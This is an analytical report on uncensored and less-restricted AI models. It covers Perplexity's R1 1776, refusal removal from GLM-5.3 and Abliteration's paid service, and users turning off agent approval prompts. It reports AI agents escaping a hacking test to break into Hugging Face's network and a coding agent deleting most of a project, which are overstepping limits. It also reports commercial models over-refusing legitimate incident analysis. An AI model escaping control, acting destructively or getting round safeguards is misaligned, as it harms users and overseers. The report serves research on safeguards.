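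Perplexity says experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. It then selected 40,000 prompts on these subjects from users who had allowed it to train on their questions, collected factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on them. It tested the result on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, and people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. On the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, the company also reports that the new version matched the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

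Perplexity removed only some refusals from R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version still refused requests about hacking, human trafficking, harassment and fraud. Someone who pays for the necessary data can therefore remove restrictions on some subjects and leave others in place.

### What outside tests found

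In English, the change largely worked. Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or standard government statements.

The researchers were less impressed by the accuracy of R1 1776's answers. They compared 600 of these with answers they got from the original R1 by bypassing its restrictions. One AI judge rated the original more factual in 62.5% of cases, and another in about 58%. These percentages are not precise, because the judges were language models and the researchers were promoting their own way around the censorship. But R1 1776 also wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which shows that a model can become more willing to discuss a subject without becoming reliable on it.

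Rager and colleagues also found that the 70-billion-parameter version discussed political subjects at full precision but refused them again after compression to 8 bits per parameter. They report that a Perplexity engineer confirmed the company's own service was running the compressed version. Naseh and colleagues had found no refusals through that service, perhaps because they tested a different version or asked different questions. The refusals after compression still suggest that the fine-tuning had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. This matters most to home users, who usually need compressed models.

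The change also worked less well in Chinese. The TechCrunch report describes tests by the developer xlr8harder in which R1 1776 refused many requests phrased in Chinese. A Hugging Face user, iliang, complained in *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue* that the model still followed the Chinese government's line when asked whether Taiwan was a country. The quoted reasoning is more mixed than the complaint suggests. It mentions Taiwan's own government, army and elections, and correctly states that most countries do not recognise Taiwan as independent, but it also includes the option of calling Taiwan a Chinese province.

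### Whether ordinary users wanted it

Perplexity's 40,000 prompts are the best evidence of ordinary demand, because they came from people who asked about censored subjects for their own reasons. But Perplexity has not said what share of all questions they represent, and someone who asks about Taiwan may not want to download a model.

Hugging Face recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in the month to mid-November 2025, about nine months after its release. It also listed 11 fine-tunes and 12 compressed versions of the model. These figures show continuing interest but not much use at home, since the full model has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 1.3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run. Automated systems and companies probably account for many of the downloads.

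Ollama, which also offers the 70-billion-parameter version, had recorded 405,500 downloads across both sizes by June 2026. That version is more practical for an enthusiast with expensive equipment, but the total does not show how many people downloaded it or how many kept using either size.

Most home users had less to gain from Perplexity's work. They could run only the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and Naseh and colleagues found that these censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. Rager and colleagues, however, found political refusals in the largest of these models. The studies used different questions and settings, which may explain the disagreement, but neither suggests that the small models were as restricted as R1.

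Businesses could also use R1 1776 in UiPath's automation software, whose *Release notes* still listed the model in July 2025. UiPath listed Perplexity's other current models as well, so this doesn't show that customers asked for R1 1776. OpenRouter's *Perplexity: R1 1776* page was still online in 2026, but that doesn't mean people were using the model.

Perplexity could have kept the modified model for its own products, but it released the parameters under a licence that *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes as commercially permissive. The release gave other people something useful and brought publicity for a model named after the year of American independence. The evidence better fits a company solving a problem in its own product than one responding to pressure from people who run models at home.

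At least one other company, Multiverse Computing, has made a similar version. Its DeepSeek R1 Slim is 55% smaller than the original and has the censorship removed, according to JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, an anonymous guide and therefore a weak source. Customers may have wanted the smaller size more than the political change.

DeepSeek's own models became more restrictive. The China Media Project (2025) examined tests in which the non-profit SpeechMap asked successive DeepSeek models 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, the share of complete answers fell from 52% for V3 in December 2024 to 30% for R1 in January 2025 and 2% for R1's May update. The update remained relatively open in English. R1 1776 could not remove restrictions from later models, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found heavy censorship in R1's May update,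 Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5.

### Whether general uncensoring lifts political limits

By mid-2025, over half of new uncensored models were based on Chinese ones, but the people who uncensored them may never have thought about Chinese politics. If they removed refusals for other reasons, they could have removed political refusals as well.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on prompts that included 14 based on European rules and about two dozen based on Chinese rules. Modified DeepSeek models complied with 80% of the European prompts, 74% of the Chinese ones and 50% of the general ones. Modified Qwen models complied equally often with the European and Chinese prompts, while modified Western models complied more often with the Chinese prompts than the European ones. Sokhansanj suggests that safety training may go deeper on the rules of a model's home region.

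The sample is too small to support much of that. The DeepSeek result comes from two models, and a gap of six percentage points is only one or two of the Chinese prompts per model. Both were also smaller models trained on R1's output, the kind in which Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship.

A bigger problem is that many of the prompts labelled "China" are requests for help with phishing, hacking or fake product reviews, which other countries also want models to refuse. Only a few are requests for political speech, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, and the published list contains no question about Tiananmen. The results therefore show that uncensored models will do many things Chinese law forbids, but reveal little about political censorship.

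Abliteration may also leave answers that follow the government's position in place, because they may contain no refusal to suppress.

### Why propaganda may be harder to remove

Standard government statements can be easy to remove. They made up nearly all of R1's censored answers in English, and Perplexity's fine-tuning eliminated them in Naseh and colleagues' test. They are also easy to add. When the researchers included 30 censored answers about Taiwan in a small Qwen model's training data, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. This suggests that such statements can be fairly shallow behavior, much like refusal.

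A slanted answer is harder to detect than a refusal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret images, using politically sensitive pictures and written questions. Across four generations of Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. One such answer called a column of tanks near Tiananmen a "military parade".

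A simple search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. Someone who tests an uncensored model by counting refusals could therefore conclude that it is free of censorship when most of the slant remains.

Stricter political training may not explain all of the increase across generations. Newer models gave answers about four times as long, which left more room for a slanted remark, and they may also have recognised more of the pictures. Slant is also hard to judge, since three human experts agreed on it much less often than on refusals. More importantly, Yang and colleagues did not test uncensored versions, so their results show that slant can grow while refusals decline but don't show whether it survives attempts to remove it.

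Some of the restrictions will probably still survive, because models learn from text that reflects decades of Chinese censorship, and fine-tuning on a few hundred subjects cannot correct everything they have absorbed. Yang and colleagues found more pro-government answers to Chinese prompts in every model, including two from Western developers. Fortune (2026) reported on research in *Nature* into how Chinese propaganda enters training data, but noted that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated Western models. xlr8harder offers a similar explanation for R1 1776's refusals in Chinese, although nobody has tested whether training data or incomplete fine-tuning caused them.

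### Whose rules count

Perplexity saw its change to R1 as repairing a defect, but a Chinese regulator would see it as removing a safety feature. One can therefore object that this case shows a conflict between two sets of rules rather than the erosion of a safeguard.

Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", refusals that most developers share, such as those on weapons or child abuse, from "local censorship", which reflects the policies of one developer or government. By that distinction, R1 1776 removed only local censorship. But the researchers used three American models to decide which prompts were globally unacceptable, so "global" partly means whatever American companies refuse. They also used an OpenAI model as their standard of neutrality. Some users rejected that kind of standard, accusing Perplexity in Hugging Face discussion titles of uncensoring R1 by adding its own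 anti-China bias.

Checking facts can settle part of the dispute. Pan and Xu received an answer from one Chinese model that identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, which is false regardless of which rules one prefers. R1 1776's claim about Qin Yongmin was also false. But people who agree on the facts about Taiwan's political status can still disagree about what to call it.

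The objection is largely right about R1 1776. People who want a model to discuss Tiananmen may be content for it to refuse help with fraud, and Perplexity's version left such refusals in place. Its popularity would therefore be poor evidence that users want safeguards against crime or violence removed.

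## Unrestricted cyber models and GLM-5.3

Some people openly want AI models to drop their restrictions on hacking. Security professionals have to understand an attack to stop it, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. By mid-2026, the leading American companies were handling this by giving their strongest hacking models only to users they had vetted.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that spring, describing it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that only trusted defenders received the model, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI made its own specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's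 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, perhaps because security teams had found it too cautious.

The Chinese company Z.ai instead published its models for anyone to download. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to a report by CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its hacking skills were similar to those of an Anthropic model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

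### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights (the model's parameters). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company wanted two more weeks to test the model and strengthen security controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use those abilities. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as the German site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026).

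Z.ai wrote on GLM-5.3's page that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Axios reported that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so Z.ai had wanted some improvement.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai says its models found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The company also offered to scan other projects for bugs and said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but it admitted it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public. Its partners therefore got a two-week head start, while defenders with access to Mythos Preview had already had about four months.

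### How well GLM-5.3 can attack software

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In his summary of them, *Open weights, no brakes*, the Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known bugs in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, and a difference that small could be chance. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 failed all of them.

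One Anthropic researcher also ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was a single session, and Anthropic presumably chose a striking one to publish. Still, it suggests that a model with a low success rate in tests can be dangerous, because an attacker can run it many times and needs only one working exploit.

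CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, sounds less alarming. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far but placed it about four months behind the best American ones. On the browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model 100%. On another exploit-writing test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. Vonk points out that CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The two assessments also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3, so a model that nearly matched it would be about four months behind, as CAISI found.

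Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI. But Z.ai's own figures also show a gain in capability, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4% on the browser test, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

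Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attacks that require several stages. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less dependable for both attackers and defenders.

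### How weak its safeguards were

Anthropic's interest matters more when it comes to safeguards. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and that simple methods defeated its refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude, but Vonk's summary shows that only one of the three methods could be tried on Claude in the same way, because the other two require access that Anthropic does not give its customers. That one method defeated GLM-5.3's refusals 64% of the time. The higher figures are largely due to GLM-5.3 being open-weight, and good refusal training might have done little to lower them.

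GLM-5.3 declined over 90% of clearly harmful requests before Anthropic modified it, and only 2% to 12% afterwards. The change cost about $4,400 and did not lower the model's score on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is far more than a hobbyist pays to modify a small chat model, but very little for a company or for a criminal group that expects to profit from its attacks.

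Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening the model, and Anthropic calls the result meaningless. Vonk suggests both can be right, since Z.ai may have added refusals that were easy to remove. It is also unknown how GLM-5.3 would have behaved without the delay.

### The first unrestricted versions

On Monday 31 August, three days after the weights appeared, the American start-up Abliteration announced a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals suppressed. The date comes from 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports. Vonk also says modified versions were online within days. If Abliteration's version worked as announced, the refusals were first removed within three days, and a hobbyist may have done it sooner.

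Abliteration runs the model on servers and charges customers for access. Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home. KIberblick put the minimum at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle, and Vonk says the model needs data-centre hardware. A paid service lets people use the model even if they could not have run the free download. It can also, at least in principle, identify its customers and cut them off.

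According to Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026), Abliteration mainly targets teams that test security by simulating attacks, analysts who study malware, and people who test banks' AI agents. 商傳媒 says the service is aimed at developers frustrated by the caution of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. These accounts describe the customers Abliteration hopes to attract, but don't show who actually pays. Still, the speed with which the company built the service suggests that it expected customers.

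Abliteration says the modified model keeps nearly all of the original's ability. But the scores it advertises on two hacking tests, 84.5% on one and 105 completed tasks on the other, are identical to those Z.ai published for the unmodified model. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Abliteration may have reused Z.ai's figures. Anthropic's test on science questions is better evidence for the claim, although it didn't involve Abliteration's version.

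商傳媒 reports that Abliteration's models still do not write about self-harm or produce sexual material involving children. Bundled removal would normally take those restrictions away too, so the company presumably kept or restored them on purpose, perhaps with a filter on its servers. Customers testing a bank's defences have no use for such material, and a publicly named company could be prosecuted for supplying it. Civitai's bans were similar, in that legal and financial pressure protected restrictions that were technically easy to remove.

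American law did not require Abliteration to keep any of these safeguards, and no federal rule required developers to include particular ones. In August the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary scheme under which the main developers would submit new models for safety checks, but it did not cover open models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous abilities without oversight. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen feared a "grey market" in which companies could buy unrestricted versions of models.

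### Security professionals

The clearest case of a professional needing a less restricted model involved Hugging Face. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network and carried out tens of thousands of actions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on Hugging Face's blog, that the company first tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, but this failed because it involved sending them large amounts of real attack data. Axios reports that the models' safeguards prevented them from helping, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

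Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a motive to publicise this story. But the problem it describes is a believable example of over-refusal. An attacker and someone cleaning up after an attack can submit the same malicious code, and a model that sees only the code has little basis for telling them apart. Vetting users is supposed to solve this, but a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday may not have time to apply.

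Neither account says that Hugging Face modified GLM-5.2. If the standard version was sufficient, the incident shows demand for a model that refuses less, but not necessarily for one that refuses nothing. Many security professionals might be content with a model that helped them analyse an attack but refused to plan one. People who carry out simulated attacks also need help planning them, and some of their requests would be identical to a criminal's.

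The security tools in 10a Labs' count of applications also suggest interest among programmers, but not how many of them were professionals.

### Criminals

Criminals showed interest in GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions. Simple tricks worked on the original model, so they had little need to wait for an uncensored version.

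Some criminals already buy malicious language models, jailbreaks and stolen access to commercial services, according to Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon. Bass expected them to replace some of these purchases with their own versions of GLM-5.2. Privacy is another reason to switch, since no provider could detect them and close their accounts.

Lin, Li and colleagues saw signs of the same demand in 2025, before models were this capable. They found uncensored models in hundreds of malicious applications, and they found criminals on underground forums sharing ways to build cheap substitutes for the malicious models on sale. The applications they counted included erotic role-play and tools for writing malicious code, so the total doesn't measure demand for hacking.

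Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a privately run model would be valuable to criminals because most of their work has no single bottleneck. A group has to break into a network, stay there and reach other machines, and one person could supervise AI agents through all of these stages. If Saxe is right, criminals would want an unrestricted model more for long stretches of ordinary technical work than for answers to a few forbidden questions. A refusal partway through could spoil an attack, just as it can spoil a professional's test.

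No one knows how many users of unrestricted cyber models are criminals and how many are security professionals, and that may not change. Both groups want private models that do not refuse, and both can download the same file without explaining why. Criminals hide what they do, and security firms rarely publish the tools they use on clients' systems. Surveys of professionals could show how often mainstream models refuse their work, but would not cover criminals.

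### Whether attackers have used it

GLM-5.3's test results do not show how much harm it has caused. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, pointed out in October that few serious attacks had been traced to the model. In June, Baker told Axios that many of the AI-written attacks seen in practice weren't very good. Criminals' skill at using AI to attack on a much larger scale, Baker said, "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

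This is a reasonable correction to the more dramatic predictions, but a lack of traced attacks is weak evidence of safety. Investigators often see only what an attacker did to a network. Even if they could tell that the attacker had used AI, they might not know which model it was or whether someone had modified it. Lambert was also writing less than ten weeks after the weights appeared, and criminals may need longer to adopt a new model.

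*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers a different reason to think the alarm may exceed the threat, though it no longer provides much reassurance about open-weight models in general. In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, never achieved the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks in the browser test, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Two months later, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's version of that test.

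Other evidence from the same period is suggestive but hard to connect to modified models. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this the same week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before the weights were public, so the attackers cannot have run a downloaded copy of that model. The later studies by Irregular and Japan's institute were done in controlled conditions, so they can't show whether criminals have succeeded with GLM-5.3.

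### Hugging Face's rule on models for attacks

Hugging Face bans models designed for hacking, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive use. Stokel-Walker found another modified GLM-5.3 by the same maker, with a less explicit name, still available in November. The maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, but that would do little to stop a criminal.

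Hugging Face appears to have judged models by how their makers advertised them, a workable rule that it did not apply consistently. Stokel-Walker found several other models still on the site that were openly marketed for cyberattacks. The makers of one, also based on GLM-5.3, called it "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working malware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

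A rule based on advertising also encourages makers to hide a model's purpose. If Hugging Face enforced it strictly, makers could rename their models without changing the parameters, much as uploaders on Civitai could relabel theirs. Searches by label would then find fewer of these models, although just as many might exist. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade, since Hugging Face could measure how often a model refuses to help with attacks. But that test would also flag models that security professionals use and some developers' original releases.

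People disagree about whether removing these models would achieve much. The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering finished versions to everyone. Anthropic's cost estimates give this argument some support for GLM-5.3, because modifying it takes money and expertise that people who download a finished version don't need, though running it is still expensive. A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on protecting their own and private companies' systems. The two positions are compatible, since a hub can make misuse less convenient for people with little skill even if capable groups get the models anyway, and better defences would help against both.

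### Developers who ship weak safeguards

Users usually remove restrictions that a developer has added, but Z.ai had already left out much of the restriction on hacking in GLM-5.2. CAISI described the model's safeguards as mixed because they blocked some requests but allowed it to help develop exploits as an autonomous agent. CAISI and its British counterpart similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

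People who wanted help with hacking could therefore use the original models, and a count of uncensored versions would miss them. The usual measures of removal fail here. Time to first removal can't be measured for a restriction that never existed, and a low number of modified versions could mean either that few people wanted the restriction removed or that the developer had released the model without it.

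Z.ai may have left GLM-5.2 permissive to attract customers. Security firms are an obvious market for a model that finds flaws, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because competing models would not help. But weak safeguards can also result from a lack of time, money or interest, and Z.ai has not said that the choice was deliberate. The delay before GLM-5.3 suggests that Z.ai saw some need for restrictions once the model became more capable.

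People removed GLM-5.3's refusals within days, even though simple tricks already worked on it much of the time. A 36% chance of refusal may be too high for someone running an automated security test or attack. Makers of uncensored models also tend to modify every notable release, whether or not its restrictions bother many people. The speed of the removal is therefore poor evidence of how many people wanted to use GLM-5.3 for hacking, though Abliteration's decision to sell access suggests that some were willing to pay.

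## Users who turn off approval prompts on software agents

A software agent acts on its own output, whereas a chat model leaves a person to decide what to do with the text it produces. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how agents work on a user's own computer in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The model requests an action, a program around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model requests the next action. A task can take hundreds of these steps. The agent usually has the same access to files as the person who started it, and with the right tools it can also send emails or spend money.

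The surrounding program carries out every action, so developers can build safeguards into it, including approval prompts. Isolation, often called sandboxing, keeps the agent away from most of the computer. A spending limit caps what the agent can cost, and an activity log lets the user check afterwards what it did. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Turning off the prompts therefore leaves the model's refusals in place.

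Several popular agents, including some built on closed models, come with an option to skip approval prompts, so the time to first removal is effectively zero. A better measure is how many people use the option. Some good data exists on that, but there don't seem to be any figures on how often users raise or remove spending limits.

### How often people approve everything

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual growth of trust, but adds that some users may just have been changing a default that made them approve every action. Part of the rise could also come from differences between users, since anyone who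 reaches 750 sessions within a few months is a very heavy user and may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from the following summer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. That figure leaves out sessions in which the user turned them off later, so it doesn't show that the habit had become rarer. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off all the prompts or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them.

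Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own automated check, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a failure. The totals also combine people who worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage, with people who gave an unsupervised agent access to everything on their computer.

No comparable usage data seem to be available for open-source agents, probably because no single company can observe how people run them. Surveys fill a little of the gap. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. The respondents came largely from the researchers' contacts and online forums and described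 their own habits, so careless approval is probably more common than they reported.

### Saved time as the motive

People who stop approving each step mostly seem to want to save time. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In March 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the default prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In *Running auto mode in production*, the company quotes an engineer named Kai, who said, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Anthropic chose that quotation to promote its product, but interviewees made the same complaint to independent researchers.

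Ordinary impatience is enough to explain why so many people turn off approval prompts. A programmer who would never look for an uncensored model can still get tired of approving routine tests. Someone running an automated cyberattack would also want an agent that never pauses.

The evidence suggests that users are selective about which protections they drop, rather than removing whatever is easy to remove. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action, though both are equally easy to click through. The 39% isn't a measure of concern for safety, since some of the rejected plans were presumably just bad plans. But it does show that people will stop and read when a request is infrequent and gives them something worth judging.

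Similarly, about 62% of respondents to the survey said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Some interviewees who had given an agent blanket approval for most actions still kept passwords and sensitive code off limits. Respondents were also more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82%) or when they trusted the tool or its maker (57%). For these people, skipping a prompt can be a considered decision about risk, although their stated preferences may not match what they do when tired.

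Employers sometimes limit how far staff can turn off approval prompts. Engineers at Kai's company hated the prompts, but the company thought letting them skip all permissions was too great a security and legal risk.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users have stopped paying attention. Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. Participants refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

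The decline fits habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps appearing. About a third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey also said they had become less careful over time. But habituation explains only a small part of the result, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Their own files were never at risk in the test environment, so they may have had less reason to read the prompts than someone working on a real project. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

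Many prompts are also hard to judge. A typical one shows a technical command on a single line, without listing the files the command will change. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt for a routine-looking script can give no sign of what is hidden in the script. Users may therefore learn little more by reading every word.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either individual approval or automated review. Participants had mostly used the rules to postpone the decision, telling the agent to ask them when the time came, and they then explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

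### Open-source agents that ask less by default

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. According to the project's release notes, its developers changed the default in early April 2026 so that OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine without approval prompts. In a later version that month, they removed a check that still blocked some commands when prompts were off, and listed the change as a bug fix.

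Days before they dropped the prompts, the same developers had strengthened another safeguard. In a test version from the end of March, OpenClaw began to block the installation of an add-on by default if a security scan failed or found seriously dangerous code. Users install add-ons only now and then but may have an agent running commands all day, so the stricter scan takes much less of their time than the prompts did. That may be why the developers tightened one safeguard and removed the other, but they gave no reason in the release notes for dropping the prompts.

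By the end of May, the developers were less satisfied with the new default. They called the setting useful for trusted or isolated machines but "too blunt" for everyday use in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. YOLO, short for "you only live once", is a common nickname for running an agent without prompts. They added an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that the user's rules do not cover and sends the doubtful ones to a person. The default was still the same in the project's documentation from late November.

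Other open-source agents also show few approval prompts. OpenCode's main agent allows most actions but prompts users about folders outside the project and files that commonly hold passwords. Pi, another coding agent, has no routine approval prompts by default. According to a conference summary from AI Engineer, Pi's creator, Zechner, does not think repeated confirmations are secure enough to be a general solution.

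These defaults make demand harder to measure, because someone who runs OpenClaw without prompts may have chosen to do so or may never have seen the setting. The developers presumably had some idea of what their users wanted, and many of them use their own tools, but a default can also turn off prompts for people who never wanted them off.

### A deleted project, and a protection that came back

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user wanted to lift the restriction for one harmless job, but turning it off left every file the agent could reach unprotected from then on. Removing refusals from chat models as a bundle similarly lifts more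 restrictions than a user may want lifted.

Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. This count doesn't give an accident rate, because people rarely file a report when everything goes well, and some reports describe flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. Prompts would not have prevented all 80 cases, given how often the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. In 31 reports, the problem was that the prompt left out information the user needed to make an informed decision.

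Of the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 23% ended in complete loss of the affected data and 17% in partial loss. Another 31% were easy to repair, usually because the user had kept earlier versions of the files.

OpenClaw has since restored at least one protection. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* said that if a command required approval and nobody could answer the prompt, the command would be allowed by default. By late November, OpenClaw's documentation said such a command would fail by default. The change mainly affects people who have chosen to receive prompts, since most commands still run without them. The documentation doesn't connect the change to any accident, so it may have been ordinary caution. This single reversal is too little evidence to tell whether harm generally leads developers to restore safeguards.

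Claude Code also keeps a few prompts that users can't easily turn off. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not automatically approve deleting certain critical folders, even when the other prompts are disabled. Users have little reason to resent a prompt that appears only before a potentially disastrous action, because it interrupts very few of them.

### Isolation and automated checks in place of prompts

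An agent can show fewer approval prompts without becoming less safe if something else limits the damage it can do. The simplest alternative is isolation, which keeps the agent away from anything important and lets it act freely otherwise. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that isolation reduced the number of Claude Code prompts by 84%.

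However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new capability. Zhong and colleagues found that only two of six leading agents had isolation switched on by default, and both offered to rerun a command outside the isolated area if it failed inside. Isolation often blocked legitimate work, and these repeated offers pushed users to disable it altogether. Isolation also doesn't protect the files inside the boundary, which are usually the ones the user is working on.

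Automated checks are becoming more common. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would use auto mode by default. In this mode, a separate model reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which people had approved. In just six cases, a person stopped a command that the check had allowed.

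The comparison is striking, even though Anthropic had an interest in the result and the testers had little to lose. Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages therefore don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general.

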